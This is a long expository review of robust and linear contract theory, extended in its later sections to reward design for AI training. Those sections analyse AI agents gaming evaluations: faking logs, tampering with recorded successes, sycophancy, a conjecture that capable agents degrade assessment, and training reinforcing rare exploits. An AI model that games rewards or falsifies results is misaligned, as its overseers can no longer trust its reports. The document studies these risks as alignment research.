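*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) gives a short argument for this result. An action with a given average value might produce only the best and worst possible results, in the proportion that gives that average. Then only a contract's payments for those two results matter, and a straight-line contract through those two payments would pay the agent the same. The straight-line contract's average payment depends only on the average value, so it performs equally well under any other probabilities with the same averages. The original contract might do worse under some of them, so its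 guarantee cannot be higher than the straight-line contract's.

Zuo then extends the result to several signals. The agent divides his effort among several tasks, and his cost rises faster and faster with effort. The principal knows the average signal that each choice of effort produces. For any contract, some linear contract, which pays a weighted sum of the signals, has at least as high a guarantee. The signals need not be valuable, because the model treats the principal's benefit from the effort separately. The result supports linear contracts, but it doesn't imply that the principal should pay a share of realized value.

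Zuo's theorem doesn't cover the running example, which has only two actions, but the example still shows why simple sums are safer. The contract that pays 1.92 for a clean log with a success relies on the two being independent. Suppose the principal knows how often each occurs but not how often they occur together. An honest agent might then produce a clean log with a success only 50% of the time, and a shirking agent might do so 10% of the time. Working would add only 0.77 to the agent's expected pay, which is less than his cost of 1. A bonus of 1.25 for a clean log, with or without a success, works however the two are related.

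The principal's choice of contract should therefore depend on what she doesn't know. A bonus for a clean log is the most dangerous contract in the table above if she may have missed some of the agent's actions, but it is a safe choice if she knows the actions and is unsure only how the log and success are related.

### How much a linear contract can lose

Dütting and colleagues also ask how much a principal who knows everything would lose by using the best linear contract instead of the optimal one. With n possible actions, the optimal contract can earn her up to n times as much. Other limits don't depend on the number of actions. If the highest expected value or the highest cost is H times the lowest, the worst-case ratio between the two contracts' earnings grows in proportion to the logarithm of H. The number of possible results doesn't limit this ratio if there are three or more.

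The worst cases for paying a share are carefully constructed. One has three actions, with expected values of 1, 10 and 100 and costs of 0, 8.1 and 97.2. The principal must give the agent a share of 0.9 to make him prefer the second action to the first, and 0.99 to make him prefer the third. Either way she is left with 1, the same as if she paid nothing. If the third action left evidence that no other action could produce, she could pay 97.2 for that evidence and keep 2.8.

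A linear contract does very badly only if there are many actions, their values vary enormously and so do their costs. Dütting and colleagues argue that few of the most popular versions of the model have all three features. In the running example, the optimal contract earns the principal only about 10% more than the best linear contract.

A share is also easier to find by trial and error, because it is a single number. A principal testing 21 levels of pay has 21 linear contracts to compare. If she instead sets a separate payment for each of six possible results, she has about 86 million contracts to compare.

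### Choosing the share at random

Carroll noticed that the principal could always do better than her guarantee if she knew which actions the agent had. No single set of actions is the worst for every contract. This suggested she might gain by choosing her contract at random, but he left open which random choice would be best. Ashwin Kambhampati showed in 2023 that a lottery over two linear contracts has a higher guarantee than any single contract, whenever the best single contract pays the agent something.

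In the running example, suppose the principal offers a share of one quarter with probability 0.4 and a share of one half with probability 0.6. The agent sees his share before he acts. Offered with certainty, the two shares would guarantee the principal 1.5 and 2 respectively, while the lottery guarantees 2.4.

- The worst unforeseen action for a share of one half is free and worth just over 4, which leaves the principal 2. If the agent has this action and draws a share of one quarter, he takes it again, but she keeps 3. Her average is 2.4.
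- The worst unforeseen action for a share of one quarter is free and worth just over 2, which leaves her 1.5. If the agent has this action and draws a share of one half, he prefers to work, and she keeps 3. Her average is again 2.4.

No other set of actions leaves her with less. An action that does the most damage under one share does less damage under the other.

This result cast doubt on Carroll's explanation of linear contracts, which seemed to depend on ruling out lotteries. Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) largely restore that explanation. They show that the principal can replace every contract in any lottery over finitely many contracts with a linear one, keeping the same probabilities, without lowering her guarantee. The agent then always receives a share of the value, and only the size of the share is random.

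They also find the best lottery. Let U(α) be what the agent can secure under a share of α. The highest guarantee is the maximum of

U(α)/(−ln(1 − α))

The principal draws the agent's share at random from the range between zero and the share that achieves this maximum. In the running example, that highest share is about 0.52, and the lottery guarantees the principal about 2.89, compared with 2.10 for the best single share. About 28% of the time, the agent gets a larger share than the 0.41 he would get without a lottery.

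The benefit can be much larger when the principal knows only one action and that action's cost is close to its value. The lottery's guarantee can then be any number of times higher than that of the best single contract. The agent may gain too. In one of the paper's examples, the best single contract pays him practically nothing and guarantees the principal 1.25, while the lottery almost always gives him a positive share and guarantees her 1.53.

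All of this assumes that the set of actions available to the agent is fixed before the principal draws the share. Kambhampati and colleagues find this reasonable when the set depends on something like the available technology, which a lottery cannot affect. If the worst set of actions could depend on the share she draws, the lottery would be useless and Carroll's original result would apply. An agent who starts looking for tricks after seeing his contract is closer to this second case.

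### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The guarantee of 2.10 allows for an agent who can produce a good deal of value for free and prefers that to producing more at a cost. Few principals worry about this, and Carroll acknowledges that his basic model is unrealistic in this respect. A principal who knows a minimum cost for producing each level of expected value can rule out such actions, and Carroll shows that a linear contract still has the highest guarantee if that minimum is a convex function of expected value.

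Such knowledge can raise the principal's guarantee a lot. Suppose the principal in the running example knows that no action can raise the expected value above 2 for less than 0.25 per unit, which is what honest work costs. With a share of 0.26, an agent who works earns 0.56. Any other action that earns him as much must have an expected value of at least 6, so she keeps at least 0.74 × 6 = 4.44. Most of the gap between 4.5 and 2.10 therefore comes from the possibility of free production, and much less from her list being incomplete.

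The number of unknown actions doesn't matter much either. Carroll's result still holds if the principal believes she has missed at most one of the agent's possible actions, as long as she allows that it could be very different from the ones she knows. The result can fail if she is sure that any unforeseen action closely resembles a known one.

The principal doesn't have to be a pessimist to find the theorem useful. Many contracts guarantee her something, and the theorem identifies the kind that guarantees the most. In *When are Robust Contracts Linear?*, Walton and Carroll (2019) say that the worst case need not describe how anyone makes decisions and can be a way to define robustness precisely. This is a good reply to the objection that real principals don't focus on the worst case. But it helps her less in choosing between shares of 0.25 and 0.41, because that choice depends on how likely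 she thinks it is that she has missed something important.

The model may be too optimistic in assuming that no action has a negative cost, which means the agent never benefits from an action except through his pay. Carroll shows that the model can allow for modest private benefits. But if the agent might be able to steal everything he produces, no contract guarantees the principal anything. By the same reasoning, she must base his pay on the value she actually receives, not on a record of it that the agent can alter.

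### Subcontractors and experts

The agent may be a company in which one person signs the contract and another does the work. Walton and Carroll study a principal who pays a supervisor, who pays a worker. Even if the principal knows the worker has a good option, she cannot be sure the supervisor will pay him enough to use it.

They find that a linear contract still has the highest guarantee if the supervisor knows everything the worker can do, or if the supervisor knows at least as much as the principal, possibly more, and aims for the best worst case. But the result can fail if the principal knows that the supervisor is exactly as ignorant as she is. The supervisor then no longer responds to changes in the contract as a single agent maximizing expected pay would, and the link between the two parties' interests breaks down. Even when linear contracts remain best, the principal's guarantee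 is higher if she can deal with the worker directly.

The result also changes when the agent's job is to gather information. *Robust Incentives for Effort*, by Carroll, describes a principal who hires an expert to help her decide which of several products to make. The natural linear contract would pay the expert a share of her profit from the product he recommends. The contract with the highest guarantee modifies this slightly by having the expert make two recommendations, one from the full list of products and one from a shorter list. The principal follows the first but pays him a share of what the second would have earned, plus an amount that depends on market conditions. The shorter list can let her reduce that amount without ever requiring the expert to pay her.

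### Delegating to an agent that chooses its own model

Sreenivas and Larson also work out the best share for their AI agent, which secretly picks a language model and a number of tokens. They assume that a model's accuracy rises with the number of tokens x, at first quickly and then more slowly, towards a ceiling M:

accuracy = M(1 − e^(−kx))

The constant k determines how fast it rises. If each token costs c, measured in units of what a point of accuracy is worth to the principal, the agent buys tokens until the next one would cost more than it adds to its pay. It uses (1/k) ln(α/τ) tokens, where τ = c/(Mk) is the smallest share at which the model is worth running at all. The principal then keeps

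M(1 + τ − α − τ/α)

This is largest when α = √τ. It has the same form as Carroll's guarantee for a known action that is worth M and costs Mτ, but here it is what the principal actually receives when she knows all of the agent's options.

The agent's choice of model complicates this, because the agent may switch to the better model only when its share reaches some threshold. To get the better model, the principal must pay a share equal to the larger of that threshold and the better model's √τ. She then compares what she would keep after paying that share with what she would keep if she let the agent use the cheap model.

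Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to six small models with publicly available weights, using mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions from many subjects. For the Llama models on the mathematics problems, the agent should switch from the 1-billion-parameter version to the 3-billion one at a share of 0.37. Their fitted figures imply that a share of 0.23 would be best if the agent could run only the larger model, so the principal has to pay a larger share because the agent's choice of model is hidden. Paying the larger share is still worthwhile, since the principal keeps about 45 points of accuracy with the larger model and 37 with the smaller one.

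With two DeepSeek models, the agent switches to the larger one when the principal pays it a 0.73 share of the realized value. She would keep about 21 points if she paid that share and 38 if she let the agent use the smaller model, so she should accept the weaker work. These shares aren't market prices, because Sreenivas and Larson set the token costs themselves and usually chose them so that the agent would switch at some point.

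They also tested whether the two parties could learn to behave as the theory predicts. A learning algorithm played the agent for 2,000 rounds, with a random share and 16 questions in each. Its switching points were typically within about 10 to 15% of the predicted ones. A second algorithm played the principal against the trained agent, trying 21 shares over 3,000 rounds. For the Llama models, it settled close to the best share. When they asked a stronger language model to make the agent's decisions, it generally chose the right model but not the right number of tokens.

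The experiments are evidence that a principal can find a good share without knowing the agent's costs in advance, at least when she can check accuracy perfectly and for free. They don't test Carroll's guarantee, because the agent never had an option missing from the theory. Carroll warns against using his theorem to justify linear contracts in models where the principal knows every action, since the best share is usually different in those models.

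## When the agent can manipulate what it is paid on

In practice the principal pays on records. In the running example these are the activity log and the note of whether the project succeeded, and the agent may be able to corrupt either. Suppose he has two options she did not foresee:

- Faking costs him 0.1 and always yields a clean log, but the project never succeeds.
- Tampering costs him 0.1 and always records a success, but produces no value. It leaves a clean log with probability 0.1, the same as shirking.

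### Faking and tampering in the running example

The table gives the agent's average pay minus his costs under three contracts. It includes two combinations that he may also think of.

| Agent's action | 1.25 for a clean log | 2.5 for a recorded success | 2.65 for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Shirk | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Fake the log | 1.15 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
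| Tamper with the result | 0.025 | 2.40 | 0.16 |
| Shirk and fake the log | 1.15 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Fake and tamper | 1.05 | 2.30 | 2.45 |

The log bonus still motivates the agent to work when he can tamper, because tampering does not improve the log. The principal keeps 4.875. But if the agent could fake the log, doing so would earn him 1.15 instead of 0.125, and the principal could again pay 1.25 for nothing.

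The quarter share has the opposite weakness, because the principal pays 2.5 whenever the record shows a success. Faking the log earns the agent nothing, so he works and she keeps 4.5. If he can tamper with the result, he earns 2.4 by doing so instead of 0.5 by working, and she loses 2.5.

She could pay only when both records are good. The payment of 1.92 that was cheapest in the original example is now too small, because working leaves the agent with 0.04 and tampering leaves him with 0.09. A larger payment t can deter either manipulation on its own. The most tempting option is to shirk and fake the log, which gives him a clean log for certain and a success one time in five. He prefers to work if

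0.54t − 1 ≥ 0.2t − 0.1

This requires a payment of at least 0.9/0.34, or about 2.65, which is more than the roughly 2.05 needed to deter tampering. The principal then pays 1.43 on average and keeps 4.57, less than the 4.96 she could have kept if the agent could not manipulate anything.

This contract works because each manipulation corrupts one record and leaves the other as evidence. It would work even if faking and tampering were free. She would then have to pay 2.94 and would keep 4.41.

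Paying only when the log is clean and a success is recorded fails if the agent can corrupt both records at once. He then gets the payment every time at a cost of 0.2, and the principal loses 2.65. A larger payment increases the problem, since a manipulating agent always collects it and an honest one collects it only 54% of the time. No other payments based on these two records would help, because the agent can reproduce exactly the pattern of records that honest work would leave. He does this by choosing at random among shirking, corrupting either record alone and corrupting both, at an average cost of about 0.15. A second record is therefore useful only if corrupting both is much harder than corrupting one. Here, corrupting both would have to cost the agent at least 2.2, more than twice as much as doing the work.

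### What the linear guarantee requires

Carroll's guarantee applies when the agent is paid a share of realized value, not a share of the value in a record it can alter. The share of 0.41 had the best guarantee of any single share in the previous section, but tampering would cost the principal 4.1 under it. A false success costs her more as the share increases.

Suppose the agent is paid a share α of the value and can be sure of earning U after costs. The value must then average at least U/α, which gives the guarantee. If he is paid a share of the record instead, only the record must average that much.

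Suppose the principal knows that the record never overstates the value by more than d on average. Her guarantee then falls by d, to

(1 − α)U/α − d

In the running example, the best share guarantees her 2.10 − d, where d is the average overstatement. Paying nothing guarantees her 2, because an unpaid agent has no reason to alter the record. If d exceeds 0.10, which is 1% of the value of a success, the best share guarantees her less than paying nothing.

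The case for paying a weighted sum of signals depends on a similar assumption. *Linear Contracts in Multitasking* (Zuo, 2024) assumes that the signal for each task equals, on average, the effort the agent puts into it. It shows that if doubling every effort multiplies the agent's cost by 2ᵏ, the principal should set the weight on each task's signal to the task's value to her divided by k. These weights don't depend on how easily the agent could inflate each signal, because the assumption rules out inflation.

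### Several tasks and one measure

An agent can distort a measure without falsifying anything, by doing more of what the measure captures and less of what it misses. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses teachers whose pay depends on test scores. A teacher can spend time on basic skills, which the test measures, or on reasoning and curiosity, which it does not.

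Let t₁ be the effort she puts into basic skills and t₂ the effort she puts into higher-order thinking. Her school receives a benefit B(t₁, t₂), and the effort costs her C(t₁, t₂). Her test results equal t₁ plus random noise with variance σ². The school pays a fixed amount plus α₁ for each unit of the test results, and r measures how much she dislikes risk. Writing rates of change as subscripts, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the best bonus is

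α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of higher-order teaching the teacher gives up for each extra unit of basic skills. The numerator is the value of better basic skills minus the value of the higher-order teaching they displace. The denominator reduces the bonus further if the test is noisy and she dislikes risk. A perfectly accurate test would remove the reduction for risk but not the one for displaced teaching. If higher-order thinking is valuable enough and competes strongly for her time, the best bonus is zero or even negative. If teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, C₁₂ is negative and the school should pay a larger bonus than it would for basic skills alone.

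In a more extreme case, the best contract is a fixed wage. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. The job is worth nothing to her if he neglects these. The contractor finds an hour of work equally burdensome whichever task he spends it on, and he is willing to work up to a certain number of hours without a bonus. If she pays even a small bonus for punctuality, he spends all his time on finishing punctually. If she pays a fixed wage, he has no reason to favour one task over the other and will divide his hours as she asks.

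This argument holds only if the agent will do some useful work without extra pay. The agent in the running example shirks under a fixed wage, so the principal gets 2 instead of 6.

Holmstrom and Milgrom offer some evidence from business. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically receive no incentive pay. A franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it, while a salaried manager with a sales bonus might neglect it. In the electronics industry, the best predictor that a company would employ its own salespeople rather than use independent ones was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales. These patterns fit the theory but don't rule out other explanations. In some workplaces economists have studied, paying by quantity did not noticeably reduce quality, so the size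 of the distortion varies by job.

The theory also suggests remedies that do not involve pay. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, then offer strong incentives only to the first. She can also forbid activities that compete for a worker's time, which is most useful when she cannot reward the work accurately.

### Measures that respond to the wrong actions

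*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that a measure can be a poor basis for pay even if the agent doesn't mind risk. In the model, the agent decides how hard to work in each situation that arises. He works hardest when his effort most affects the measure, which may not be when it most affects value.

The problem has a simple formula in a model with several tasks, the kind that Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, uses to separate a measure's distortion from its risk. Let each unit of effort on task i add fᵢ to the value and gᵢ to the measure, and let an effort of aᵢ cost the agent aᵢ²/2. If he receives a bonus b for each unit of the measure, he chooses aᵢ = bgᵢ. His effort follows the measure, and f has no influence on it. Leaving risk aside, the bonus that maximizes total value minus cost is

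b = Σfᵢgᵢ / Σgᵢ²

The vectors f and g have one coordinate for each task. If θ is the angle between them, the best bonus achieves a fraction cos²θ of what the parties could achieve if the principal could pay for value directly. If g points the same way as f, nothing is lost, whatever the length of g, because the principal can adjust b. If the two are at right angles, the measure is useless and the best bonus is zero.

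Suppose the agent can do both useful work, which adds 1 to the value per unit, and gaming, which adds nothing. If both raise the measure equally, the best bonus is one half, and the parties achieve half of the possible net value. If gaming raises the measure three times as fast, the best bonus and the share achieved both fall to a tenth. With a bonus of 1 in that case, the principal would get three units of gaming for each unit of useful work, and the agent's efforts would cost 5 and create a value of 1.

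The angle depends on how the agent's actions change the value and the measure. A strong correlation between the two in past data doesn't guarantee a small angle, because the correlation may come from things the agent cannot affect, or from a time when the agent had no reason to game the measure.

### The cost of falsification

In these models, the agent's response changes gradually with his pay. Falsification can be more abrupt, and its extent depends on its cost. *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) studies two parties who share a risk. One dislikes risk and has an uncertain income. Both parties can observe this income, but he can falsify it at a cost. For a broad class of costs, the best contract that leaves him no reason to falsify is constant up to some level of income, then rises by less than one unit for each additional unit of income.

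A principal who pays on a record faces a similar limit. If it costs the agent γ to falsely raise the record by one unit, he profits from doing so whenever his pay rises by more than γ. To prevent falsification, she can increase his pay by at most γ for each unit of the record.

In the running example, tampering costs so little that the principal can pay at most 0.125 for a recorded success without provoking it, but she needs to pay 2.5 to make the agent work. The quarter share would be safe only if tampering cost at least 2, twice as much as honest work, and the log bonus only if faking cost at least 1.125. Both thresholds exceed the cost of honest work because a manipulator is certain to be paid and an honest agent is not.

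Lacker and Weinberg also find that the best contract may allow some falsification. With the payment that requires both records, the principal keeps 4.57 only if an agent who works leaves his log alone. But faking the log as well would raise his chance of being paid from 0.54 to 0.6, which is worth 0.16 to him and costs him 0.1. To remove this temptation, the principal would have to cut the payment to 1.67, and then the agent would not work. She does better to lower the payment to 2.5 and let him fake the log. He still works, and she keeps 4.5.

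### How paying for a signal reduces its information

Even when manipulation does no direct damage, it can make a record less informative. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik 2019) models people who differ in their natural action, what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, how easily they can raise their action above that level. Observers see only the final action. As the stakes rise, they learn more from it about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

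A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose people receive a reward s for each unit of the observed action, and a person with natural action n and gaming ability g responds by raising it to n + sg. If n and g are unrelated and have variances Vₙ and V_g, the fraction of the variation that reflects natural actions is

Vₙ / (Vₙ + s²V_g)

With equal variances, this fraction is 100% when there is no reward, 50% when s is 1 and 10% when s is 3. For simplicity, s is fixed here. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the reward comes from what observers infer, so it is weaker if observers trust the action less.

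They also point out that showing the action to more observers can harm those who already see it. If a second employer starts to use the same test score, applicants have more reason to game it, and the first employer learns less from it.

The log in the running example loses information in the same way. When agents do not fake their logs, a clean log is nine times as likely from an agent who works as from one who shirks. If half of the agents who shirk start to fake their logs, the probability of a clean log without work rises from 0.1 to 0.55, and the ratio falls to 1.6. A principal who estimates likelihood ratios from logs made before she rewarded clean ones may therefore choose the wrong contract, even if her statistics are accurate.

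### When a scoring rule can induce honest effort

Rewarding some measures can still encourage honest effort even though gaming is the fastest way to raise each one. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, show exactly when this is possible. In their example, a student has a fixed amount of effort, and a teacher who wants the student to study grades a test and some homework. Studying improves both grades, while cheating improves only the test grade and copying answers improves only the homework grade.

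Suppose each unit of effort adds 2 points to both grades if the student studies, 3 to the test grade alone if he cheats, and 3 to the other grade alone if he copies. Matching one unit of studying would take two thirds of a unit of cheating and two thirds of a unit of copying, or 4/3 units in total, so studying raises both grades with less effort. If the teacher weights the grades equally, a unit of studying adds 2 to the final score and a unit of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If grades rise in proportion to effort, any weight on the test between one third and two thirds makes studying the student's best choice. With a weight of 80% on the test, cheating adds 2.4, so the student cheats.

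If cheating and copying each added 5 instead of 3, he would need only 0.4 units of each, or 0.8 in total. He could then match everything that studying does and have effort left over to raise his grades further, so no choice of weights would make him study.

The general result uses the same comparison. Let aₖᵢ be the amount that a unit of action k contributes to measure i. For the action j that the evaluator wants, Kleinberg and Raghavan define its substitutability as

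κⱼ = min Σₖ yₖ, subject to Σₖ aₖᵢyₖ ≥ aⱼᵢ for every measure i and yₖ ≥ 0

κⱼ is the least total effort that matches a unit of action j on every measure. It cannot exceed 1, because the agent can always use action j itself. If κⱼ is below 1, no rule that rewards better measures can make the agent choose j. If κⱼ equals 1, some weighted sum of the measures will make the agent put all its effort into j. A similar test applies to combinations of actions. The results of these tests do not depend on how much effort the agent has or how quickly returns diminish, although the right weights do.

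Their result covers only what a score can induce, because the evaluator gives up nothing by awarding a high one. A principal who pays with money also has to consider the cost. In the running example, she could withstand either manipulation alone by paying separate bonuses of 2.57 for a clean log and 2.89 for a recorded success. These bonuses would cost her 4.05 on average and leave her 1.95, slightly less than she would have if she paid nothing. The single payment for both records together costs her only 1.43.

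The evaluator must also know how each action affects each measure. If the student discovers a quicker way to cheat, κⱼ can fall below 1 and the evaluator's weights may stop working. Kleinberg and Raghavan call this assumption important and leave the case of an uninformed evaluator to future research.

### The finite-evaluation model

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply multitask theory to AI systems and reach a much stronger conclusion. They argue that reward hacking is unavoidable under any realistic evaluation and will become worse as systems gain access to more tools. They start from five assumptions, which they call axioms:

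1. The quality of the work has N dimensions, and N is at least 2.
2. The evaluation reduces quality to K numbers, and K is less than N.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has finite resources to divide among the dimensions.
5. With T tools that it can combine, the number of dimensions is at least T + φT(T − 1)/2, where φ is the fraction of tool pairs that interact.

The fifth assumption reflects the idea that each tool, and each interacting pair of tools, adds something the agent must get right. For example, an agent that can search a database and send email may do each correctly and still email the wrong record.

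Let wᵢ be the value of dimension i to the principal and rᵢ its weight in the reward. The agent behaves as if it gave dimension i a weight of

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation does not cover it

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the reward, rather than the principal's own goals, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang propose to estimate it by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. The distortion index Dᵢ is the agent's weight on dimension i divided by wᵢ. It is lowest for the dimensions the evaluation misses, where it equals 1 − λ.

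They propose that developers calculate the index before releasing a system. A reward model is a program, so a developer can measure how strongly its score responds to each quality. If raters often prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one, the reward will give too much weight to pleasing the user. The index would then predict sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear.

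### Which conclusions follow from the axioms

Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts too little effort into dimensions the evaluation does not cover, and they acknowledge that this is an instance of Holmstrom and Milgrom's result. Beyond the axioms, their proof assumes that some valuable dimensions have no effect on the reward, which doesn't follow from K being less than N. For example, an evaluation could combine 100 dimensions into a single score that weights each one exactly as the principal does. K would be 1 and N would be 100, but an agent that maximized the score would do what the principal wanted.

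They anticipate an objection of this kind and reply that a single score controls only one direction in the space of qualities. One direction is enough if it is the direction in which value increases. In the running example, realized value is a single number, and rewarding the agent with a share of it gives the agent no reason to fake or tamper. Few real scores are this accurate, but the distortion comes from their errors, not from the use of a single number.

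The index is also less reliable than they claim, even within the model. They say that the agent puts more effort into a dimension with a higher index if effort is equally productive everywhere, but this also requires the dimensions to be equally valuable. Suppose one dimension is worth 4 and has an index of 0.5, while another is worth 1 and has an index of 1. The agent gives the first a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1, so it puts less effort into the second despite its higher index.

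They also claim that a covered dimension gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1. This can fail because the agent has a fixed effort budget, so its effort on one dimension also depends on how much the reward favors the others. Suppose three dimensions are equally valuable, have indices of 3, 1.5 and 0.5, and produce quality equal to the square root of effort. The best split gives each a third of the effort. The agent gives the second only about 20%, even though its index is 1.5 and the reward gives it twice its true weight. A developer who treated an index above 1 as a warning of excess effort would miss that this dimension gets too little.

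If the number of dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools, and the evaluation budget grows more slowly, the covered fraction K/N approaches zero. This follows from the fifth axiom and a further assumption that each dimension needs its own evaluation, which uses some minimum amount of the budget. That assumption is doubtful, because one test of the finished work can detect failures in many combinations of tools. Wang and Huang also accept that N depends on how the analyst divides up quality. They say this does not matter as long as K is less than N, but the claim about tools concerns the ratio K/N, which changes with the analyst's choice.

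The other part, that the distortion grows as coverage falls, does not follow. Suppose all dimensions are equally valuable, quality is again the square root of effort, and the reward gives each covered dimension its true weight. If λ is 0.8, the principal loses 17% of the best achievable value when the evaluation covers half of the dimensions and 25% when it covers a sixth. But she loses only 7% when it covers one in a hundred, and the loss shrinks towards zero as coverage falls further. Diminishing returns limit how much effort the agent puts into the few covered dimensions, and it divides the rest of its effort evenly among the others.

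If λ is exactly 1, the agent ignores everything the evaluation does not cover, and the loss approaches 100%, but Wang and Huang assume λ is below 1. Whether falling coverage is harmful therefore depends heavily on how much the agent cares about the task apart from the reward and on whether that changes as it gets more tools, neither of which the axioms determine.

Wang and Huang report no experiments. They show that their model is consistent with sycophancy and unnecessarily long answers, two behaviours that researchers had already documented. But either behaviour could have a simpler explanation, which is that the reward gives weight to the wrong things. Wang and Huang propose a proper test, in which the same AI model is given tool sets of different sizes and measured on qualities the evaluation ignores. If they are right, its performance on these qualities should get worse as the number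 of tools rises.

They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will start to degrade the evaluation, for example by producing work that is harder to assess, so that past some threshold a more capable agent could leave the principal worse off. The running example shows how this could happen. Under the quarter share, the principal keeps 4.5 as long as tampering costs the agent at least 2. If the cost falls slightly below that, he tampers and she loses 2.5.

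A general increase in ability need not have this effect, because it may also make honest work easier. If work costs the agent w, the principal needs to pay 2.5w for a success, and the agent will tamper only if tampering costs him less than 2w. If both costs halve and the principal halves the payment, the agent is no more inclined to tamper than before. The danger arises if his skill at manipulation improves faster than his skill at the work, or if the principal leaves the payment unchanged.

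## How far the contract results apply to reinforcement learning

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares designing AI rewards to writing contracts. No contract covers every situation, and law and custom fill the gaps. A repairman paid according to how long a machine keeps running knows not to take parts from the machine next to it, even if his contract doesn't mention this. A reward function also has gaps, but an AI system may not fill them as a person would. The paper therefore proposes research on how to build systems that can fill them that way.

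Their comparison suggests that developers could also borrow results about incentives. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The reward function acts as a contract.
2. The model responds to it as an agent would, by choosing whatever pays best after costs.
3. The developer doesn't know everything the model could do.
4. The developer cannot see how the model reached its result.

Each premise is only partly true of training, and the differences affect which of the earlier results still apply.

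### A reward costs the developer nothing

A reward function has the form of a contract, because it assigns a number to everything the developer may observe. But firms value informative signals because they lower the cost of paying employees. A developer has no such cost, since a reward is only a number that the training algorithm uses.

In the running example, the log was useful only because it reduced what the principal had to pay. If payments cost her nothing, she would keep the project's full expected value of 6 under any contract that made the agent work, whether or not it used the log.

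The case for rewarding realized value is stronger when rewards cost the principal nothing. If the agent receives a share α of the value, the value in the running example must average at least 6 − 1/α, whatever unforeseen actions the agent has. A principal who pays with money keeps only 1 − α of this value, so she has to balance a higher guaranteed value against a smaller share for herself, and her best α was 0.41. If she pays nothing, she can make α as large as she likes, and her guarantee approaches 6 as α grows.

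The reward should still be proportional to the value. Suppose one approach produces a result worth 7 half the time and nothing otherwise, while another always produces a result worth 1. If the reward is 1.5 for the result worth 7 and 1 for the result worth 1, the second approach receives more reward on average, although the first produces three and a half times as much value on average.

Training and running a model do have costs. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, treat computing resources as an AI agent's cost of effort. They describe how the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, declined on complex engineering tasks. Claude Code's creator attributed the decline to two changes, one that let the model decide how long to think and one that set its default effort to a middle level. Both were meant to save tokens and time. If a developer subtracts a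 charge for tokens from the reward, the model also has a cost of effort, and the size of the reward matters again. In the running example, if the charge for working is 1 and the reward for success is less than 2.5, the model will learn to shirk.

The size of the reward also matters if the developer penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, which is a common way to preserve its fluency. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, analyse a model that maximizes its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how much the probabilities of its responses have changed. The solution is

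new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)

In the paper's example, β is 1, and the starting model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the rewards equal these values, the trained model gives the neutral answer 23% of the time, and the average value to the user is 1.23. If the rewards are instead 0 for the slanted answer and 3 for the neutral one, the trained model gives the neutral answer 69% of the time, and the average value rises to 1.69.

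Larger rewards move the model further from its starting point, which can lead to reward hacking, so Wang and colleagues cap the reward. Under the cap, the best rule gives the maximum reward to every response the user values above a threshold and nothing to those below it. The threshold equals the average value the user gets from the trained model.

A cap on the reward makes informative signals useful again. Suppose a model in the running example works on a tenth of its attempts before training, β is 1, and the reward cannot exceed 5. Rewarding every success makes the average reward for working 2 higher than for shirking, and the trained model works 45% of the time. Rewarding every clean log instead raises the difference to 4, and the trained model works 86% of the time, provided it cannot fake the log.

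### The model learns only from what it tries

An agent in contract theory understands the contract and compares all the options before acting. A training algorithm only strengthens behaviour that the model has already tried. If a model tries a trick that exploits a flaw in the reward once in a million attempts, a training run of 100,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of including it. A model that tries the trick once in a thousand attempts will do so about a hundred times in the same run, and the algorithm will reinforce it each time. A flaw that is harmless with one model can therefore be disastrous with another.

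A penalty for moving away from the starting model gives some protection against rare exploits. With β at 1 and a maximum reward of 5, the formula implies that training can make a response at most about 148 times as likely as before. An exploit that began with a probability of one in a million would still occur in fewer than two attempts in 10,000. Without the penalty, the exploit could in theory become the model's usual behaviour once the algorithm has found it. Carroll's worst case, in which the agent takes any option that pays better, is therefore too pessimistic about a short training run and more realistic about a long one with a capable model.

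Employees can change their behaviour when their contracts change, but developers usually keep a trained model's parameters fixed once it is in use, so habits learned in training can persist even when there is no reward. A principal who pays for a falsified success loses money immediately, whereas rewarding one in training does its harm later, by making the model more likely to falsify results, perhaps for users who offer it nothing for doing so. Good habits can also carry over, including to work that nobody checks.

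*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives some evidence that such habits last. In its task, a model can use tools to get noisy clues about a hidden target before guessing. Each clue carries a penalty, and the best strategy can be calculated exactly. Models trained with different rewards learned different ways of deciding, and in a pretrained language model these differences persisted when the researchers reworded the task. Rewording is a small change, so the experiment doesn't show how far the habits carry over to very different situations.

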